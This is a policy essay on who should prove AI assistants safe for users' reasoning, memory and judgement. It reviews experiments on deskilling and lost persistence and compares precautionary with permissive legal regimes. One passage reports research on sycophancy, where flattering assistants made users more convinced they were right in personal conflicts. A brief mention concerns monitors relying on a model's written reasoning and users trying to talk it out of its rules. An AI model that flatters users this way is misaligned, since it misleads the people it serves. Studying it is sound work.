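# Who bears the burden of proof for the cognitive safety of AI products

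## What does it mean to ask who must prove an AI assistant safe for the mind?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes and carries out tasks on request. People use assistants for a lot of the thinking they used to do themselves, and researchers have begun to study whether regular use changes how well people reason, remember and judge on their own. There is little evidence so far. Either the companies that sell assistants or the critics, regulators and injured users who suspect harm must produce better evidence, and someone must decide what happens to the products in the meantime. Lawyers discuss such duties as questions about the burden of proof.

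On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Five weeks earlier it had reported more than one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed the seven most important things to know about the safety of the launch. They included the model's skill at finding security flaws, its resistance to users who try to talk it out of its rules, how far monitors can rely on its written reasoning, and how it handles dangerous requests. None covered how a year of daily use affects a person's ability to reason without AI. Nobody could have measured that for Astra, which was new. Earlier assistants had been available long enough to study, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI risks that more than 100 experts helped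 prepare, found little research that follows users over time.

OpenAI does test for some effects on vulnerable people. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for conversations about self-harm and for emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* explains that the company had earlier added psychosis, mania and similar emergencies to its routine checks. These tests score the model's replies, so a model can do well on them without anyone having measured a user's thinking before and after a conversation.

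Other developers' documents have a similar gap. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) ran a keyword search through the technical documents that seven leading developers published with their models from 2022 to 2025. Hate speech, weapons and false information came up often, but lost skills and addiction were hardly mentioned. A keyword search can miss work described in other terms, and it cannot detect unpublished tests. Still, if the developers had good long-term data on their users' reasoning, some trace of it would probably appear in these documents.

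So who must find out what a year with Astra does, and may OpenAI go on selling it until somebody has?

### What cognitive safety covers

Cognitive safety means that ordinary use of a product does not unacceptably harm users' reasoning, memory, skills, persistence, judgement or hold on reality. The product at issue is the everyday AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot or agent that a company offers to the public for ordinary tasks without claiming a medical purpose.

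Skill, the most familiar item, is usually measured by how well a person does a task without the assistant. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) distinguishes experts losing skills from learners failing to acquire them. The two need different tests because an expert can be compared with their own former level, while a learner who never acquired the skill can only be compared with other learners.

Memory includes both the facts people stop memorizing because a device stores them and recall of their own work. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with AI had trouble remembering parts of them. Persistence is the willingness to stay with a hard problem before asking for help. Ordinary test scores may not reflect it, because someone can have the skill to solve a problem but give up after a minute. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (2026) lists motivation among the things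 that over-reliance may undermine, and proposes tools that support "productive struggle" rather than bypass it.

Critical judgement is the ability to decide whether an answer deserves belief. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), guided and reflective use of AI can support critical thinking, while unstructured use shifts people's effort from analysing answers to accepting them. The definition refers to ordinary use because a product might be safe in a classroom with a good teacher but unsafe in the way most people use it.

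A person can also reason well and still end up with opinions that came from the tool. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted the opinions they expressed in the text and then the opinions they held. Independence of belief therefore needs a separate entry. Severe reactions such as delusions also need one, because they are too rare to show up in an average. Platform data in the same review suggest that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 490,000 people at the time, show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. The review found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness, and people in crisis may just use chatbots as everyone else does.

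Emotional reliance on an assistant belongs on the list only where it affects one of these outcomes, for instance when an attached user stops questioning what the assistant tells him. Cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool or another person, can free attention for something better, so it is not a harm in itself. A poor score on the first day without an assistant may reflect only a change of habits. Bengio and colleagues say that one of the main problems for policymakers is telling short-term adjustment from lasting change.

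### Four parts of a burden of proof

People use "burden of proof" to mean several things. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, separates the burden of production, roughly the duty to bring evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which covers who loses if the evidence falls short and how strong the evidence must be. A dispute about a product on sale also raises the question of what the maker may do until the dispute is settled.

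A court relies on the evidence the parties bring, as *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* points out, so if nobody has done the study, the side with the burden of production loses. But the side that must produce evidence may not be the side that must persuade. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* gives the example of a murder trial in which the defendant pleads self-defence. He must offer some evidence of it, though not much, and the prosecution must then persuade the court beyond reasonable doubt that he did not act in self-defence. A law on AI assistants could divide the burdens in the same way. It could require OpenAI to run and publish a year-long trial of Astra, but leave a regulator to persuade a court that the results show harm. Or a public agency could pay for the trial because it distrusts company research, while OpenAI loses its permission to sell Astra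 if the results are not reassuring.

Who must persuade matters most when the evidence is balanced. The US Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) has an unusually clean example. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, objected to the education plan that a Maryland school district had offered him. An administrative judge put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then put the burden on the district, and the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The change of burden had changed the winner. (The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, as the side seeking relief.)

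The Supreme Court added that very few such cases end in a tie. With AI assistants, ties may be common. Solum observes that the burden of proof makes no difference when a jury is certain and decides the case when a jury knows nothing. What we now know about the effects of a year of daily use is much closer to nothing than to certainty.

To illustrate the standard of proof, suppose researchers follow two large groups for a year, one using Astra and one using no AI, and then test everyone's reasoning without AI help. The Astra group scores 0.05 standard deviations lower on average. (A standard deviation measures how spread out a group's scores are.) The 95% uncertainty range runs from 0.15 standard deviations lower to 0.05 higher.

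- If critics must show a loss with 95% confidence, they fail, because the range includes no loss at all.
- If critics need only show that some loss is more likely than not, which is the usual standard in civil courts, they succeed. Reading the uncertainty as a bell curve, with no earlier evidence to weigh, the chance of some loss is about 84%.
- If OpenAI must show with 95% confidence that the loss is smaller than 0.1 SD, it fails, because the range includes larger losses.
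- If OpenAI need only show that this is more likely than not, it succeeds, again with a chance of about 84%.

Either side can win or lose on the same data. The result in this example also depends on how large a loss has to be to count, which is not a matter of procedure. The critics had to show any loss, while OpenAI had to rule out only a loss of 0.1 SD or more, so whoever sets that threshold may decide the outcome before the trial begins.

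The fourth part is what happens before the results come in. The statute in the Schaffer case has a "stay-put" rule, under which a child remains in the current school placement while the parties argue. For a product, the effect of such a rule depends on when the dispute arises. Before 3 September it would have kept people on the earlier model, and afterwards it keeps them on Astra. Other interim rules could limit sales to adults or to a certain number of users. Since the trial would take at least a year, the interim rule could affect more people than the verdict does. It is also independent of the other three parts. OpenAI could bear the whole burden of proof and keep selling during the trial, or critics could bear it while sales wait.

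### Precautionary and permissive regimes

Under a precautionary regime, a product stays off the market, or restricted, until its maker shows that it is safe enough. Under a permissive regime, a company may sell the product until someone else shows that it does harm. Most real systems lie between the two, and one legal order can use both. In the European Union, consumers must in most cases show that a product is dangerous, but not for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to the EUR-Lex summary *The precautionary principle*. For other products, the authorities may require the maker to prove the absence of danger, case by case. They can also require less than that. When the European Commission announced its guidelines on the principle in 2000, it mentioned measures that assign responsibility for producing the scientific evidence, which need not decide who prevails when the evidence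 is inconclusive.

The "precautionary principle" in European law is looser than a precautionary regime. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) found no universally accepted definition of it and reported that most experts do not think it calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. Someone can therefore favour precautions about AI assistants, such as research funding or public warnings, and still oppose making OpenAI prove an assistant safe before launch.

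Regulation of information technology has mostly been near the permissive end. *From bans to recalls* (2026), a paper on companion chatbots from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that regulators have for decades treated information technology differently from drugs and medical devices, whose makers must prove them safe before selling them.

Rules also differ in when they apply. Premarket approval requires a company to get a regulator's permission before it sells a product, while a lawsuit for damages comes after harm has occurred. A rule's timing does not determine whether it is precautionary or permissive. An authority can take a precautionary approach after sale by pulling a product already in use and making its producer prove it safe before it returns. Rules that apply before sale can also be permissive, such as one that makes a company publish its tests before launch but lets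 it sell the product whatever the results.

### The calculator objection

Everything so far assumes that losing the ability to do something unaided can be a harm, which many people doubt. Pocket calculators left plenty of adults rusty at long division, and drivers who follow satellite navigation get little practice at finding their own way. Many of these people think the convenience is worth it and would not give up the tool to get the skill back. The doubters ask why an assistant that writes first drafts should be different.

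History supports the objection. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, note that writing, numeracy and machines all took over mental work, and that this often reorganised thinking without weakening it. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further. On their "extended mind" view, which Chalkidis and Søgaard summarise, a tool that someone can reliably draw on works as an external part of that person's thinking. If so, the score that matters is the one the person and the assistant reach together, rather than the person's unaided score. The dispute is then about when, if ever, people need to manage alone.

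People still need a skill they have delegated when, for example, they have to check the tool. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so people lose little if they can't verify its answers, but an assistant can give a wrong answer in the same fluent prose as a right one. Gutoreva and colleagues add that the assistant now does the explaining and weighing of evidence that a person would need to catch the mistake. They see the danger in unstructured delegation, not in deskilling as such. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a trial with almost 1,000 consultants in which those with AI did better work but were worse at identifying the tool's limits and more confident in its abilities. The argument for checking is weaker when errors are rare, and where assistants become as dependable as calculators, checking by the average user adds little. The argument remains stronger for questions with no answer to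 check against, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage.

The objection is harder to sustain for children. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that calculators do adults little or no harm, but they mean adults who already know arithmetic. Schools commonly teach arithmetic before they hand out calculators, which suggests that children need the skill first. A ten-year-old who has never written an argument unaided does not yet have the equivalent skill, and Bengio and colleagues warn that early contact with AI may influence how children's key skills and habits develop. At a May event on AI bots and health held by Brookings (2026), one speaker described early evidence that direct use of chatbots poses risks to young people's cognitive development, but approved of narrow uses that teachers run.

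People can also lose access to an AI assistant because of an outage, a price rise or an exam that doesn't allow it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) compares users of AI with pilots on autopilot, who may become less attentive and less able to react to the unexpected. The comparison is weaker where the stakes are lower. Most lapses of an everyday assistant are probably less like a cockpit emergency than like a driver's phone dying, when the driver can stop and ask the way. But a person who uses one assistant for everything loses help with everything at once.

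Finally, users may not know what they are giving up. Someone who can no longer do long division finds out the first time he tries, but a decline in judgement is harder to notice because he has to use that same judgement to detect it. Chalkidis and Søgaard also expect skills to atrophy partially over time, without a sudden loss that would alert users. A defender of assistants can answer that adults often make ill-informed choices and that the law mostly lets them, perhaps with a warning label. That is a fair answer for adults, but someone would have to measure the loss before a label could state how large it is.

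## What is known about how AI assistants affect thinking?

Researchers have begun to measure such losses, mostly over minutes rather than years. In the most useful studies, they randomly assign who gets an assistant, because people who lean on AI may differ from others in ability, motivation or free time. They then take the assistant away and test everyone unaided, because good work done with AI may reveal little about what a person can do alone. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that when more than 1,000 students at Bocconi University worked on a business case, those with ChatGPT scored almost a full point higher on a five-point scale. It mentions no later test without ChatGPT, so what the students learned is unclear.

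### A quarter of an hour with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning. The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, while a control group that worked alone throughout solved 74%, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations (SD). The AI group also skipped more problems (20% against 11%). Pay did not depend on right answers, so Liu and colleagues read skipping as a sign of giving up.

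Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers cleaned the data. They dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone who was very bad at fractions could pass that filter with GPT-5 supplying answers, but not in the control group. After this and an attention check, the AI group had lost 6 of its 191 members and the control group 43 of its 163. The remaining control group was therefore stronger.

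The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone took a short entry test without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the assistant did. Exclusions were now nearly equal, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 SD, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.36. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the controls 7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

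A third experiment tested reading comprehension, and its analysis included 168 of the 201 recruits. Those who had lost the assistant answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the controls. They skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the controls. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. The evidence for lower persistence therefore depends mainly on the smallest experiment and the flawed first one, while the evidence for lower scores is stronger because it held up after the correction.

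The GPT-5 group's lower scores don't necessarily mean that anyone got worse at fractions. The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems, while many people with GPT-5 had practised on few. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems had also appeared in the practice set, which favoured people who had worked it out themselves. Missing practice is a real drawback, but that is a weaker claim than saying people lost ability.

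Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't show that answers do harm or that hints are harmless. Those who ignored the assistant altogether scored 89%, far above the controls, probably because they were already good at fractions. The groups did not differ significantly on the entry test, but it had only three easy problems and could not distinguish competent people from very good ones.

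In September, *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reported a near-repeat of that experiment, using fractions problems with 704 adults in the UK. People who had practised with an assistant solved 62% of the unaided test, and those who had practised without one solved 65%. The gap is roughly 0.09 SD, and I estimate that its 95% range runs from a loss of about 0.3 SD to a gain of 0.14 SD. The result is compatible with both the loss Liu and colleagues found and no loss, so, as in the Astra example, neither critics nor a company could meet a 95% standard with these data.

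The assistants also differed. Maier and colleagues' assistant offered guidance first and gave a full solution only when asked, and fewer than 40% of its users ever asked. Between problems, some participants also saw messages about how much help they had taken and what that meant for their learning. The messages reduced requests for full answers and raised unaided scores, though the effect on scores only just passed the test the researchers had set in advance. Because the participants who saw the messages were chosen at random, this is better evidence that the kind of help matters than the comparison between people who chose answers and people who chose hints.

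### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI improved students' test scores. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about and write an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. One group could use any AI tool, and the other could use ordinary web resources but no AI. On a test immediately afterwards, which everyone took without help, the group allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points above the control average of 56.3%. On a second test a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Both differences equal 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less on the second test.

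Some of the immediate gain may not reflect learning, because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a third of the gain. However, only about two-thirds of the students with access used AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average for the whole group.

How students used the AI seems to have mattered here too. About half of the users worked with it, typically by asking it to explain things, and about a third had it do the work for them. A week later, the first group still had a lead of 0.29 SD on the knowledge test. The second group's lead had fallen to 0.19 SD, small enough to be due to chance, and their essays no longer earned the higher marks they had with AI. Students again chose for themselves how to use the AI.

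Other randomized experiments have had mixed results. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils given a version of GPT-4 that would answer directly solved 48% more practice problems, then scored 17% lower than other pupils on a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session. Contractor and Reyes put that loss at 0.19 SD. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that a second version, which gave hints designed by teachers, largely removed the harm. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is some of the strongest evidence that design can protect learning.

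Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task with an unfamiliar programming library. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the engineers prompted to use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the rest averaged 67%. The AI group did worst on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an assistant's work. The experiment came from Anthropic, which sells such assistants, so at least one developer has published a result against its own commercial interest.

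*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm on a test taken soon after the assistant was removed, and a modest gain among less educated participants. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam. Those with an AI tutor based on the course text gained 0.34 standard deviations. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026), in *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, found that studying with AI displaced other study without changing exam results overall.

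Contractor and Reyes set their own results beside 22 others from 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This is good news for AI in education, but it is little evidence about the average user of ChatGPT. Many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors, and nearly all of this research concerns people who are trying to learn something, whereas someone who asks an assistant to write a complaint to the landlord usually just wants the letter.

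### Tutors in schools

The longest randomized trials test AI tutors, which companies or teachers set up to coach pupils. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used Google's assistant in two of their four weekly maths lessons. Those classes gained 0.26 SD over classes with standard lessons, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.49, and pupils who started out stronger gained most. Google ran the trial on its own product, though it paid an outside organisation to write and give the tests. Pupils sought direct answers in only 5% of their conversations. Teachers planned each lesson and led a discussion after it, support that a teenager using a chatbot alone does not have.

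*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khan Academy, an online learning platform, and its AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the platform achieves without AI. They seldom opened the tutor, so they had little exposure to it even over two years.

Getting students to use an AI assistant more may not be enough to improve their results. A randomized campaign at a university in Chile encouraged econometrics students to use an assistant built for their course. Reported use went up, but midterm results did not improve.

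### Tests after weeks, months and years

Almost all the losses so far appeared within an hour of using the assistant. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), tested for a loss after 45 days. He had 120 business students in Brazil prepare a short presentation on a topic in AI, half with ChatGPT and half with traditional materials. On the later test, which was a surprise, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations.

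The trial has several weaknesses. Only 85 students took the test, although similar numbers dropped out of each group. Barcaui did not check whether the traditional group avoided AI, but any use of it would probably have narrowed the gap between the groups. The test also covered all the topics, while each student had prepared only one. Nobody was tested right after studying, so the result cannot show whether the ChatGPT group forgot faster, as Barcaui argues, or learned less to begin with. The ChatGPT group had studied for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the traditional group.

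The longer-term evidence comes from school records. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county over 30 months. It compared the change in pupils' marks after they started using AI with the change among pupils who never used it. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework so quickly, and did it so well, that the AI had probably done it for them. Exam scores fell little among users who spent as long on homework as non-users.

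The drop in exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations, several times larger than any effect in the randomized experiments. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the effect is about half as large by the more common measure, which would still be very large. The two groups had almost identical marks and trends before AI use began, which supports a causal reading. But pupils reported from memory when they had started using AI, and a pupil who loses interest in school may take up AI and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fell this sharply among pupils who didn't use AI.

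The estimates for the high-school and college entrance exams, which each province runs, are less certain. The average loss across all users was about 7%. Losses of 18% and 24% appeared only among pupils who had used AI for two years or more, who were rare in 2023. If the pattern is real, short experiments understate the harm of outsourcing homework to AI, but this county alone is too little evidence for an exact figure.

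Data from the United States are consistent with this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares maths problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot, such as word problems, with those that are harder to hand over, such as graphing problems. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, students' odds of answering correctly under supervision fell by 25% on the easy-to-hand-over problems relative to the others. The researchers could not see whether students used AI, as FutureEd's *From the Field* points out. But a general decline in maths should have affected graphing problems too, and they showed no such decline.

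Small studies add little here. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* (rojasc) compared course sections with and without AI for a semester and found no significant difference in grades, but with 57 students it could have detected only a very large effect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Rani and colleagues) followed people through four weeks of AI dialogues and found that their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder items might explain the decline.

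In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a study that drew a lot of attention, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, over three sessions. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas and had trouble quoting their own essays. Lower brain activity is expected during an easier task and does not by itself mean damage. A fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote without it, is more interesting but had only 18 participants across the groups that switched. The sessions were spread over four months, but writing four essays in that time is very different from using ChatGPT every day.

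### Working adults

The most cited evidence on experienced professionals comes from Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced an AI tool that flags possible growths. Scientific American reports that the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool was introduced and 22.4% after. A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the researchers did not assign the tool at random to doctors or clinics, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months. The tool marks images on a screen, so the study applies to everyday AI assistants only by analogy.

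Surveys provide even weaker evidence. Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) linked heavier use of AI to weaker critical thinking. But people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) correctly says that such evidence does not establish a decline.

### Judgement and reliance

Most of these tests have a correct answer. Everyday assistants also advise people on quarrels, careers and beliefs, where a person can go wrong in ways such tests don't measure. In a March 2026 paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users and flatter them. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also preferred that assistant and wanted to use it again, so a company that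 follows its users' ratings may make the problem worse. Because the experiments randomly assigned what people read or talked to, they support a causal claim about immediate judgement, but they do not show whether years of agreeable advice change how someone handles conflicts offline.

An AI assistant can also make people's beliefs more accurate. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 375 people had an AI dialogue aimed at a misconception, had a neutral AI dialogue or read a textbook correction. Over two months, the advantage of the corrective dialogue over the neutral one shrank by 15.8 points. About 62% of that shrinkage came from changes in the neutral group, so most of it was not due to people returning to misconceptions the AI had corrected.

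It is unclear whether users can judge their own dependence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reviews experiments in which people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done. Maier and colleagues report that the Turkish pupils did not notice that practice with AI had hurt their exam results. The Middlebury students who had worked with AI were more accurate, guessing that it had added 3.8 points to their score a week later, when the measured gain was 5.1. Those who had not used it guessed 25.

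OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of reliance over weeks in 2025. Almost 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and the researchers varied the kind of voice and conversation. Heavier users reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. Heavier use may not have caused this, because participants chose how much to talk and lonely people may talk more. All participants used ChatGPT, so the researchers could not compare use with non-use, and they did not test reasoning.

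*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared people who gave up AI for two weeks with a control group who kept using it. Among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the break ended, those who had taken the break were still less lonely than the controls. The study did not test whether they also reasoned better.

### Why the results disagree

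Differences in set-up explain a good part of the disagreement.

| Study | Help on offer | Compared with | Unaided test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Answers or hints at once | Practice without AI | Immediately | −0.20 SD |
| Maier and colleagues | Guidance first, answers on request | Practice without AI | Immediately | About −0.09 SD, not significant |
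| Bastani and colleagues | Direct answers | Practice without AI | Same session | −0.19 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary AI tools | Web resources, same time limit | After a week | +0.27 SD |
| Barcaui | ChatGPT, at the student's own pace | Notes, books and web search | After 45 days | −0.68 SD |
| Google | Tutor in lessons led by teachers | Standard lessons | End of the trial | +0.26 SD |

People seem to lose most when the assistant does what they need to practise. People get better at fractions by doing them, so copying an answer removes the practice. Learning what carbon capture is depends more on reading and understanding, so a good explanation can help. Results from several studies that did not randomize the type of use are consistent with this. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who stayed mentally involved during the conversation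 did better alone afterwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles and a simulated assistant, people asked for more help when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Weaker solvers presumably ask for more help anyway, so I would not rely on these two studies without the Turkish trial.

Study time may matter as much. At Middlebury everyone had the same 35 minutes, and the AI group used about as much of it as the others. Barcaui's students could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT stopped after little more than half the time the others spent. When he adjusted for hours, the gap in scores fell from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. So people may learn more per hour with AI and still end up knowing less, because they study for fewer hours. Contractor and Reyes themselves warn against concluding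 that wide adoption will raise learning. Outside a laboratory people use AI largely to save time, so experiments that fix study time probably overstate how much it helps learning.

A study's conclusion can also depend on what it compares AI use with. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. It had no group that practised alone, so its results don't show how much either kind of tutor added. In Tennessee, the AI tutor looks mildly useful compared with ordinary remedial sessions, but unnecessary compared with the same platform without AI.

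The results show no such consistent pattern with the delay before testing. The gain at Middlebury lasted a week, and two earlier experiments that Contractor and Reyes cite found gains of 0.41 SD after a day and after a week. Barcaui found a loss after six weeks. A gain could turn into a loss over time, but these studies differ in too many other ways to establish whether the delay explains their different results.

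### From minutes to years

The randomized experiments show that an assistant that gives people answers can lower their unaided scores within minutes, and that other uses can raise those scores for at least a week. It is plausible that harm builds up when pupils outsource their schoolwork for months, and the Chinese and American records support this, but nobody has confirmed it with random assignment. The evidence is thinner for adults who already have the skill, because most experiments are about learning and the colonoscopy study has no proper control group.

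Nobody has measured what years of ordinary use do to an adult's reasoning, memory or judgement. The two-year trial in Tennessee tested a maths tutor that children rarely opened. *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities* (Chen and Yu, 2025), a registered trial with 600 people, will not fill the gap either, because performance will be measured while one group still has AI, with no unaided test afterwards.

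Long studies also risk describing products that are already out of date. *StudentBench* cites the rapid improvement of AI tutors as a reason for testing only immediate gains. The Middlebury students used GPT-4o and the people in the fraction experiments used GPT-5, but by the time those results appeared, OpenAI was selling, or about to sell, a stronger model. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so trusting it does less harm, but it can also take over more of the work, which leaves the user less practice. It is not known which of these effects matters more.

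It is also unknown whether any loss is permanent. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they cannot tell whether the effect would last even a few hours.

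## When effects are uncertain, who should have to prove what?

Evidence about the effects of years of use takes years to collect, and companies are already selling assistants. Lawmakers have to choose a default before anyone knows what those effects are. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls this the permission question of whether the creators of a new technology must ask officials before they release it. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that they should not have to. In his view, the burden of proof rests on those who favour precautionary rules, who must explain why an experiment should be stopped before it starts. Environmental campaigners had already argued the opposite about chemicals and pollution.

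### What precaution asks for

The best-known statement of precaution, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, but it leaves them free to choose the measure. A government could apply the same rule to AI assistants by funding long trials while sales continue.

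In January 1998 the American Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. In their joint statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the harm is neither serious nor permanent, and put the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The organisers complained that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult task of proving what had hurt them.

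The Wingspread group did not say how much a proponent must show. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle's effect depends on this. He borrows four versions of the principle from the law professor Richard Stewart. Applied to Astra, the mildest would let regulators act without decisive evidence of harm. Another would add a margin of safety, such as capping daily use well below the level at which any study had found a loss. A stricter version would require the best available technology, perhaps an assistant that gives hints before answers, unless OpenAI showed that its ordinary version posed no appreciable risk. The strictest would keep Astra off the market until OpenAI had shown this. The last two versions both put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but the hint-first rule would let people keep using Astra.

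### Who can find out

One argument for putting the burden of proof on the maker is that the maker has better access to the evidence. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen an old case against France over nuclear tests in the Pacific. France was now testing underground at Mururoa atoll. The court refused, and Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented (International Court of Justice, 1995). By New Zealand's account, France had allowed only three limited scientific missions at Mururoa and none at a neighbouring atoll where it had set off larger explosions. Weeramantry reasoned that a country in New Zealand's position may struggle to prove a danger because the country causing it holds most of the information.

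Weeramantry thought the court could either ask New Zealand for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer, or presume the tests were dangerous unless France proved them safe. He thought international law already gave the court enough support to put the burden on France, but he left it on New Zealand and found that New Zealand had met it.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) extend his reasoning to AI developers and argue that developers should fully understand a product's dangers before selling it. They are writing about human extinction, a far graver threat than weaker reasoning. They also concede that a reversed burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the court itself said that a precautionary approach alone does not reverse the burden.

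OpenAI's position also differs from France's. France knew where it had drilled and what it had exploded, whereas OpenAI probably doesn't know how a year of using Astra affects people's judgement. But OpenAI could find out, because it can see how long people use Astra and could give a hint-first version to a random half of those who agree to take part in a trial. Outsiders lack these means, so Strömberg and colleagues had to rely on pupils' memories of when they had started using AI.

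This is a strong reason to make OpenAI produce evidence, but a weaker reason to rule against OpenAI if the evidence is inconclusive, because a company that has opened its records and run an honest trial has given up most of its advantage. New Zealand made a similar fallback request, asking the court to declare that France could not lawfully test before assessing the environmental impact. Weeramantry noted that if the tests were as safe as France insisted, the assessment would defeat New Zealand's claim.

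### The incentive not to look

If OpenAI may sell Astra until somebody else proves harm, not running a year-long trial will often be the better commercial decision. The trial could give OpenAI a claim to advertise if it found no cognitive loss, but it could also give regulators and injured users evidence of harm. Companies do sometimes publish awkward results, as Anthropic did when it found that programmers learned less with an AI assistant, and some may want a reputation for candour. But Anthropic's experiment was small, and a large trial of a company's main product would cost more and could damage sales much more.

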